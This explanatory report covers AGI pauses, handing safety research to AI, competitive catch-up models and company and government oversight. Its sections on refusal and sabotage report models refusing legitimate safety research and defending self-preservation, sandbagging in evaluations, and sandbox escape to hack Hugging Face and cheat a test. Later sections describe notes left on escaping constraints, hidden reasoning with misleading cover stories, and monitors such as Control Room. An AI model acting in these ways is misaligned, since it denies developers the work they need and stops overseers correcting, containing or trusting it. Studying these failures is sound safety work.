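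However much people rely on an AGI to help judge the successor, that AGI may itself be unsafe. An aligned AGI might recommend the successor because the successor is safe, while a scheming AGI might recommend it because it expects the successor to share its goals. If both would give the same advice, people can't use it to tell which kind of AGI they have.

To escape this circle, people need evidence that does not depend on the AGI's honesty, such as results they have reproduced themselves. A developer can collect a lot of this evidence while it uses the AGI as an assistant and checks its work, but will get much less after it defers to the AGI. Greenblatt suggests that the AIs could also argue for deferring to them, but people would have to discount the argument because a misaligned AI would also try to persuade them.

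### Sabotage and refusal

A misaligned AGI could sabotage safety research or put less effort into it. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the model its staff used most, counts altering the results of safety research as sabotage if this raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Withheld effort may be harder to recognise. If an AGI did its best on new products but put much less effort into alignment, the developer might conclude that alignment was the harder problem.

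Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage by four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another AI simulated the users and the tools. The researchers varied four things:

- The research had different aims, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics.
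- The assistant had different tasks, such as writing training data or summarising experiments.
- The model under study was either the assistant itself or a different model.
- The assistant worked either alone or with a user.

An AI judge flagged a small share of the four models' runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, mostly cases in which the model had a reasonable justification for a poor choice.

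However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, while the other two refused much less. The aim of the research affected refusals most. Overall, refusals did not depend on whether the assistant was helping to change itself or another model. This suggests that the models were not mainly protecting themselves, although an assistant might also have refused to help change another model because it expected that model to replace it.

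When the models refused, they sometimes objected to the research itself, for example on the grounds that a model's self-preservation could be valid. At other times they said that an AI should not help to train itself, or that such a broad task needed human approval. A cautious developer might welcome the last two reasons. A model working alone sometimes stopped refusing after two or three automatic reminders to finish the task.

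Souly and colleagues also ran into refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 would not format text describing their test scenarios, and it refused to help with a project on test recognition until a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. The early Opus 4.5 refused that project even with the explanation.

An open refusal delays the work, but the developer knows about it and can use another model or have people do the work. Before its release, an AGI might refuse to do the research the developer most needs, such as work on changing a successor's values. If the developer trains the AGI to stop refusing, the developer should also check that the AGI has not started doing the same work badly.

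The absence of confirmed sabotage is limited evidence, because a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. The early Opus 4.5 also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models recognised the safety research scenarios more easily, partly because the work was so sensitive. Real safety research might make a model suspicious for the same reason, in which case its behaviour in the tests could still be representative.

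Evidence about newer models is less reassuring. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to. According to the company's safety overview, these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was holding back on safety tasks it disliked. This is one employee's suspicion rather than a measurement. But OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably miss covert underperformance, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

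### What deference would require

In Greenblatt's version of deference, the AIs' work would include dealing with outside dangers, such as a less careful AI project. People would still make the long-term choices that depend on values, such as how to govern the world, and could correct the AIs or shut them down. He sets three main requirements:

- The AIs must not be scheming. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers solve this separately. He thinks that if a careful developer had months of lead time, most of the remaining risk would come from scheming.
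- They must be competent at work that people cannot check, and apply that competence fully. An AI that writes excellent code might still do poor conceptual research.
- They must have good judgement. They need to anticipate new dangers, recognise what they do not know, and choose when to slow down, often without learning soon afterwards whether they were right.

He thinks matching top human experts in these respects would be a reasonable target for AIs. He expects this to be enough even though those experts disagree strongly about AI risk, because AIs could settle many disagreements by experiment and pursue several strategies at once. Worse judgement might make the work several times slower without ruining it. His argument is weaker for questions that no experiment can settle in time, which may include some of the most important safety questions.

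The AIs would also have to stay aligned through an enormous amount of work. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, each copy would do about 21 years of human work in five months. Over such a period, the copies might adopt one another's mistakes or gradually change their aims, even if each had behaved well in a few hours of testing.

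A developer could look for such changes in a long trial. If the AIs were going to have five months after the handover, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. Greenblatt thinks the main obstacle would be judging the result, because people might need many months or years to check a project of that size. The developer could also test whether the AIs can reproduce or improve on unpublished conceptual research.

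Greenblatt expects this testing to be "a huge mess" if a developer has only a few months, particularly if capabilities are still advancing. It would depend heavily on human judgement, which AIs could not easily speed up until people were ready to defer to them. He would much prefer a few years.

### Whether each generation would improve the next

The first AIs to take over safety research might not need to be perfectly aligned. If they are good enough, they could make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves, and those successors could do the same. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works a "Basin of Good Deference", like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim.

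An invented example shows why the starting point could matter so much. Suppose an AI that gets a share x of its important safety decisions wrong builds a successor that gets x²/0.2 of them wrong, and each later generation follows the same rule. The edge of the basin is then at 20%, because the error rate shrinks with each generation if it starts below that level and grows if it starts above.

| Generation | Decisions wrong, starting inside the basin | Decisions wrong, starting outside it |
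|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 22% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 13% | 29% |
| 4 | 9% | 43% |
| 5 | 4% | 92% |

The two starting points lead to opposite results but look almost the same at first. A test of 100 decisions would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, too large to show which side of the edge the first AI was on. With a real AGI, developers would not know where the edge was either.

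Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works and how easy it is to reach. If there is no basin, people could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but not on making later deference safe, so they would need another long-term plan. He considers it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

An AI with a slightly wrong idea of alignment might sincerely train its successor to share that idea, and the successor would then pass every test its predecessor had written. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about hidden errors in research applies to this kind of honest mistake. The process of AIs training their successors can correct itself only if at least one generation notices a fault that the previous one did not see.

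The trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 is some evidence that an AI can improve another of similar ability. But it covers only one step, and people chose the ten faults and how to measure them. A better test would have weak models align their successors for several generations, while people measured faults that the models had not been told about. If those faults shrank with each generation, it would be more believable that there is a basin in which models make their successors better aligned than themselves.

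The AIs would also have to improve alignment quickly enough. If aligning each generation took ten times as much work as making it more capable, a less careful rival could overtake them even though their own systems were getting safer. Greenblatt expects this extra work to eventually become a small share of the total, but thinks it could be substantial before then. The AIs might gain time by sharing their safety methods with rivals or helping to arrange an agreement to slow down.

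He tentatively puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and only a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as a month. This figure is his judgement and isn't based on a calculation. It also leaves out the chance of not getting a good start. If a developer had a 50% chance of a good start, and a bad start always led to failure, a 90% success rate after a good start would give it a 45% chance of success overall.

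### Why defer to the weakest AI that can do the job

Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed for safety research and strategy. He expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, even on tasks where they aren't scheming. They would also be more dangerous before the handover, while the developer still hoped to contain them, and more harmful if someone stole or misused them.

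Greenblatt thinks it is rarely worth waiting for a smarter AI just because it might work faster. AIs at the level of top human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. The slow part would be the months people need to prepare to defer to AIs, and a smarter AI would do little to shorten them. The first AIs could also decide later to hand over to a more capable system, after studying the question for much longer than people could.

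This advice is less useful if the minimum is already very high. Strategic decisions offer few examples, so an AI might need to learn from small amounts of information as efficiently as the best human experts. If it could also train on far more material than anyone could read in a lifetime, it might quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that deference does not require this ability, but he isn't confident, and says the uncertainty makes deference look substantially less attractive.

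He acknowledges that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks", but recommends it for a developer that cannot buy more time and whose alternatives look worse. He thinks that in a desperate enough case it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. A developer could misuse this reasoning by exaggerating how close its rivals are.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. The alignment roadmap that accompanies it deals with a less favourable situation, in which the leading company has at most a year's lead and cannot count on governments to hold back its rivals. Greenblatt helped to write this roadmap, so it is not independent support for his views. It is also a rough draft. The plan has four phases:

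1. Preparation lasts until AIs speed up the labour of AI research and development about threefold. Until then, AIs are too weak to be a major danger to humanity's survival by themselves, and they do not yet transform safety research.
2. Mitigation and elicitation begins when scheming becomes a serious concern and AIs become very useful. The company tries to prevent harm while getting as much good safety work out of the AIs as it can.
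3. The pause begins when the AIs are capable enough for a handover. The company stops increasing their general capabilities and spends most of its lead on making them aligned and better at safety work.
4. The post-handoff phase begins when AIs take over the management of further AI development. They get whatever remains of the company's lead.

The pause happens after the company has an AGI and before it releases it, but ends with a handover to the AIs inside the company. The AIs could then be making the company's strategic decisions before the public has used them.

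The minimum capability for a handover is defined by what the AIs could do if they were aligned, so an AI can reach it and still be unsafe. More capable AIs speed up safety research and are more informative to study, which seems to be why the roadmap's plan is to wait until this point. Beyond it, the danger is likely to grow, while people can benefit only as quickly as they can understand the AIs' work.

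Gan's results usually favoured an early pause, which is a reason to question this timing. The roadmap effectively assumes that research on stronger AIs will be productive enough to justify the delay. It allows a company to slow down sooner if the company has a large lead or cannot contain its AIs long enough to reach the minimum, and to go further if it has very reliable ways to prevent scheming or if smarter AIs could do much more useful research under supervision.

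If alignment looks too hard, the company might stop developing AI, let a rival overtake it, and offer that rival its safety methods. It might instead try to create detailed computer copies of human brains, which could work at the speed of AIs. The roadmap's low-confidence guess is that this would take three to five years of massive effort even with powerful AIs, much longer than the lead it assumes the company has.

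According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of following the plan. This can be consistent with Greenblatt's estimate of a more than 90% chance of success, because that estimate assumes a good start. If the chance of takeover were above 50%, and every failure led to takeover, the chance of a good start would have to be below about 56%. The greatest danger would then come from the work before the handover, including the months when the company was deciding whether to trust its AGI.

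### Handing over without deciding to

A company could also end up deferring to its AGI without deciding to. The roadmap predicts that companies will increase capabilities too quickly and put off a formal handover because they want to keep people involved. As the AIs speed up, people will be too slow to follow what is happening, and the AIs will be in charge in practice.

As an AGI's output grows, staff could gradually come to trust it with work they haven't checked, without ever deciding to. As a rough calculation, suppose one person can check ten workdays of AI output in a day. At OpenAI's reported 3.1 workdays of agent work per human workday, staff could check everything in about a third of their time. At 100 workdays, they could check only 10% even if they did nothing else, and at 1,000, only 1%.

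In the example of the successor, staff might begin by repeating every important experiment. A few months later they might repeat only a small sample, then just read the AGI's summary, and finally approve whatever it recommended. Each step would seem reasonable if the previous one had caused no trouble. Anthropic's staff did something similar on a small scale with Mythos Preview, checking it less often because it was usually reliable.

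Greenblatt thinks companies may avoid openly deciding to defer to AIs because that sounds more frightening than training stronger ones. A company could then let AIs run its capabilities research without having prepared them to do good safety work, and so take on most of the danger of deference anyway. To prevent this, it could decide in advance how much of each kind of work people must check, and stop expanding the AGI's role when the checking falls behind.

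A deliberate handover can still go wrong if the company's leaders reject the AGI's advice, for example by ordering it to proceed at almost full speed when it recommends slowing down. Greenblatt also expects an honest AGI with good judgement to say things the company would rather not hear, such as that its leaders have been reckless. The company would have an incentive to train the AGI not to say such things, which could damage the honesty and judgement the company was about to rely on.

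## What cuts the time short, and who decides that it is over

A developer may hold back an AGI for less time than it planned because of rivals, thieves, its own next model or an accident during the research. If none of these ends the pause, someone still has to decide when it has lasted long enough.

### How much time different plans assume

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political support they need. Plans with more support get more lead time:

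| Plan | Support | Lead time | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures the time | 1 to 3 years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Alignment work, then a quick and possibly rough handover to AIs |
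| D | A small team inside the company has little backing | Less than in Plan C | Getting safety research out of the AIs with limited computing power, and preparing for a handover |

Plan E is for a company where hardly anyone works on the problem and the priority is to win more support. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The difference is only partly due to time, since a company backed by governments could also spend more on safety.

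Bostrom's pauses are often longer than one company has time for. In the earlier example with a 20% starting risk, the best pause lasted 13 months, four months longer than Plan C allows.

### How quickly a rival could catch up

Open-weight models are one limit on a developer's lead, because anyone can download them and they can't be recalled afterwards. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the best of them about six months behind the best closed models in August 2026 and described the gap as stable for several years, though this is one commentator's estimate. A developer's lead may be longer than its products suggest if its internal models are ahead of its public ones, as Brinton calculated for Anthropic.

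If the leader stopped, a rival six months behind might need more than six months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches up with a stopped leader after:

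T = (1/δ) ln(1 + u)

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that the spread of ideas closes each month, and u is how many times as much the follower gains from those ideas as from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u were about 3.9 and δ about 13%, a follower that had been keeping pace six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. It would close 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

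The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much the follower must copy for both to be true. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share. A follower that relied almost entirely on its own research would catch up in little more than six months.

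The result also depends on the follower having less computing power than the leader. With equal computing power, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Two leading companies in the same country may be closer to this case, so a company should be careful about planning on a full year.

A leader might also slow down instead of stopping. In Gan's example, the leader can stay ahead by putting about 0.86% of its computing power into making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If it puts in 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Even a leader that stays ahead loses part of its margin, so any later stop would have to be shorter.

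Losing the lead for a while may not decide the outcome. In the example, if the leader stops for 36 months, the follower passes it but then has nobody left to copy, and the leader still reaches the strongest AI first. A temporary lead would matter more if the follower could turn it into a lasting advantage before the leader recovered.

### Stopping together

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other while they do safety research. In Gan's example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. An agreement therefore helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

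These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the strongest AI. If the other country continues until it does too, the chance after a 24-month joint pause is 79%, so almost all the benefit depends on this assumption.

An agreement also gets harder to keep as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips and a country that cheats later can advance faster. In the example, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time, so both countries have to pay for closer and closer monitoring.

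Monitoring eventually costs the two countries more than the agreement is worth to them. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 25.5 months if each country could verify that the other was doing as much safety research, or 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, it would not be worthwhile even at the start.

Gan had no evidence for how much each country values survival and control, so these dates are only illustrations. All of them fall far short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. The monitoring is also so weak that a country would have about a 68% chance of cheating undetected. It deters cheating only because a country would lose too much if it were caught for the risk to be worthwhile.

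### Theft

A thief who copies the weights gets the model at once, without paying to train it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer no longer has a lead over that thief. It also has much less reason to delay release, because holding the model back no longer keeps it out of use.

Stolen methods do less immediate damage because a rival still has to train its own model with them. Under Gan's simpler formula, a follower that absorbed the leader's ideas twice as fast would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. Stealing an older version of the model that closes half the gap would have about the same effect. The developer would lose only a third of its time because the follower would have closed that half quickly anyway.

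*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. An employee could also steal them. An insider might even get a well-behaved AI to hand its own weights to a foreign government, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

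Safety research can increase this danger because researchers need deep access to the AGI, and thousands of copies of the AGI may need it too. A developer can limit the danger by keeping the weights on a few guarded computers and letting people work with the model only through them, though this would slow some research on its internals.

### When the system speeds up its own replacement

An AGI that does safety research can also help build its successor. Suppose people alone would need 12 months to build the next model and nine months to finish the safety research on the current one. The research would be finished three months before the next model. Now suppose the AGI triples the speed of all the work on the next model but only half of the safety research, because people have to do or check the rest. The next model would take four months and the safety research six, so the stronger model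 would arrive two months before the research was finished.

These numbers are invented, but companies already use their models this way. Transformer notes that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure measures how much sooner the next model will arrive, because a company also has to choose experiments and wait for training runs.

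In November 2026, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* mentioned a recent report that Anthropic had used AI to speed up model development significantly. The report raised concern about how close companies were to recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build stronger AIs by themselves.

OpenAI has written that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company also thinks the decision must depend on human control and on informed democratic choices. But people were still in charge of everything in the example above, and a threefold speed-up was enough to end the research too early.

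A developer could reserve its AGI for safety work. That would help only partly, because some of the results, such as a more reliable way to train models, would also help build a stronger model. The developer's rivals might not make the same choice.

### Harm from models that nobody has released

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It had removed their guardrails and put them in a sandbox, a restricted computer environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to do this. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI didn't notice the escape for several days, and that the models hacked other companies too.

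Anthropic then checked its own records and found that, as early as April, several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments.

For the test, OpenAI deliberately left off safeguards that the public versions of these models have, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that internal models often have not had much safety testing, and that this may have contributed to some recent incidents.

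Removing guardrails makes sense in such a test, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But it also makes some of the research people want to do before release dangerous, and that research may harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on people who were not passengers.

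Some harm may also outlast the model that causes it. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how agents could escape the company's constraints. If a later model reads such notes, researchers may find a problem in it that its own training did not cause.

An incident also uses up research time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. In August many tasks were still waiting for more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety work to these environments, but safety researchers need to run code too. A similar pause in research with an AGI would use up weeks of the developer's lead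 over its competitors.

### Should companies use unreleased models for AI research?

Brinton's rule against using unreleased models for a company's own research would deal with part of this. A company could not use a hidden model to build a stronger hidden model. It would first have to make the model fit for public use, and outsiders could then examine it.

The AGI could do alignment research before its release only if the rule exempted safety work. Someone would then have to decide which research counted as safety work, and a result such as a better training method would be hard to classify.

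More seriously, the rule gives companies a reason to release early. A company that wanted its AGI's help with research would get it sooner by ending the pause, and an exemption for safety work would not remove that incentive. The release would also give criminals a chance to misuse the AGI and rivals a chance to learn from it. The rule would therefore need a separate standard that a model must meet before release, enforced by someone outside the company.

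In November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating nearly the opposite arrangement, in which a company keeps its strongest models internal. A company that did this and also followed Brinton's rule could study its strongest model but could not sell it or use it to build another, so it would have much less reason to train such a model.

### The pauses of 2026

Nobody has yet had to end a long pause between building an AGI and releasing it. But OpenAI has stopped and restarted work on its strongest models, which gives some idea of how a company makes such a decision:

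- In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It used the time to secure its research environments, attack them in search of weaknesses and expand its monitoring.
- It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.
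- On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
- It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains.

The pauses with known lengths lasted 11 days and two weeks, much shorter than the months or years in Bostrom's examples. OpenAI tied the August restart to a condition instead of a date. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety research, as saying that teams could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

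Many of those requirements were about containment. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, reports that OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet by the time training resumed on 1 October. Staff can test whether a computer has an internet connection. To release an AGI, they would need to know how it will behave once it is online, and no test shows this as directly.

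### What evidence OpenAI now requires

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

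According to The Insider, by November any research task in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. OpenAI had therefore made safety cases compulsory within two months of calling rigorous ones an aspiration. An approved safety case may still be much weaker than one an aviation regulator would accept.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment. It tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees use a model for practical work, the model can reach more of the internet and the company's systems, so safety depends more on whether it is aligned.

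The decision to start using an AGI internally may matter more than the decision to release it. By the time of the review before external release, the AGI may already have spent months working on its successor.

Stopping a model has become much faster than deciding whether to restart it. Software monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff should pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

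A system called Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks the most advanced research models until it works again. It therefore stops models when in doubt, and a company could treat release the same way by keeping the AGI internal unless the evidence for releasing it is good enough. The company would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

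That evidence may get worse as models improve. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) summarises the Axios report, in which anonymous sources say that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. If they are right, a safety review that relies on what a model writes would be least reliable for the most advanced models, where review is most needed.

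### Who decides inside the company

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, but in November the company still described a role for both the advisory group and the committee.

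The people who decide are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. Several employees of leading AI companies fear that their executives will put profit before safety and have lost touch with how serious the risks are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. These employees are anonymous. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused profitable work though no law required it to, which is some evidence against their fears. An employee also took OpenAI's earlier withdrawal of a popular internal model as a good sign, because it slowed the company's own research.

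A rival's release can influence the decision to end a pause even if the rival is still behind. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this did not increase the overall risk. A company that wanted to end a pause could argue that the danger already existed and that its own release would add little. If several companies reasoned this way, they would all end up following the standard of the least careful one.

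Promises to pause are also easy to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features companies' policies shared in 2025. Anthropic has since removed its pledge to pause unilaterally. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, it has still chosen to delay some work, including the first stage of training for a recent model, to strengthen security first. It also told Axios that it might slow down or hold back releases even if that cost it money. Such delays are evidence of what the company's current leaders are willing to do, but they do not oblige the company to do it again when the cost is higher.

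### Outside assessors

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
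- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking as examples of what those tests should catch.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

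The assessors have some independence. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, and if OpenAI removes confidential evidence, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Transluce can't publish its results about models that remain internal, which are the models that matter most before a release. Thezvi, who describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise.

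Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio that such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

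According to thezvi, no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The four organisations investigate and report, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue training or release a model. Their findings could still make a bad decision harder to defend, if they come in time.

A six-week study could not have informed an 11-day pause unless it had begun earlier. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer that wants outsiders to help it decide about an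 AGI would therefore need to give them access before the AGI exists, so that they already know the developer's systems and records.

### What governments can decide

State laws give officials little power to prolong a pause. Transformer explains that California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. The law sets no minimum standard for safety practices, and officials cannot order a company to change its practices on the basis of a report. From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not of whether the plans are any good. The Hugging Face attack apparently did not count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

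ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court could punish a company for ending a pause recklessly, but probably only long after the release.

The federal government has asked companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. It has discussed how it would assess them for cybersecurity risks but does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell what result would lead the government to object, or whether 30 days is long enough.

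The government can also act suddenly. In June 2026 it used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that it could comply in time only by disabling both models for everyone, and that the government had given it only a spoken account of one narrow way around the safeguards. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, objects in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the order was not based on any published threshold or independent review. Krikorian also thought the models could have helped people fix insecure software, so withdrawing them had a downside for safety.

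Companies have begun to ask for shared rules. In September OpenAI said it would work for international standards on when development should slow down or stop. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that companies would exceed only if they understood their models' behaviour well enough. Altman supported the idea. Common limits would put a company that paused at less of a disadvantage, since its rivals would be waiting too. They would also need the kind of monitoring Gan describes, because a company could gain a great deal by secretly continuing development.

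In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an AGI project run by the US government, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models and any extension of their permissions. The project would need a safety case to pass each checkpoint. Either its leaders or its technical staff could call an emergency pause, and staff who thought a decision was unsafe could appeal anonymously through a representative.

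A private company could adopt some of this without a new law. It could let its safety staff stop the work, and agree in advance that only a board without a financial stake could restart it. The board would need its own experts and direct access to the AGI's test results, so that it didn't have to depend on what the company chose to show it. It would also have to be ready to meet at short notice, because a rival's release or a theft could force a decision within days.
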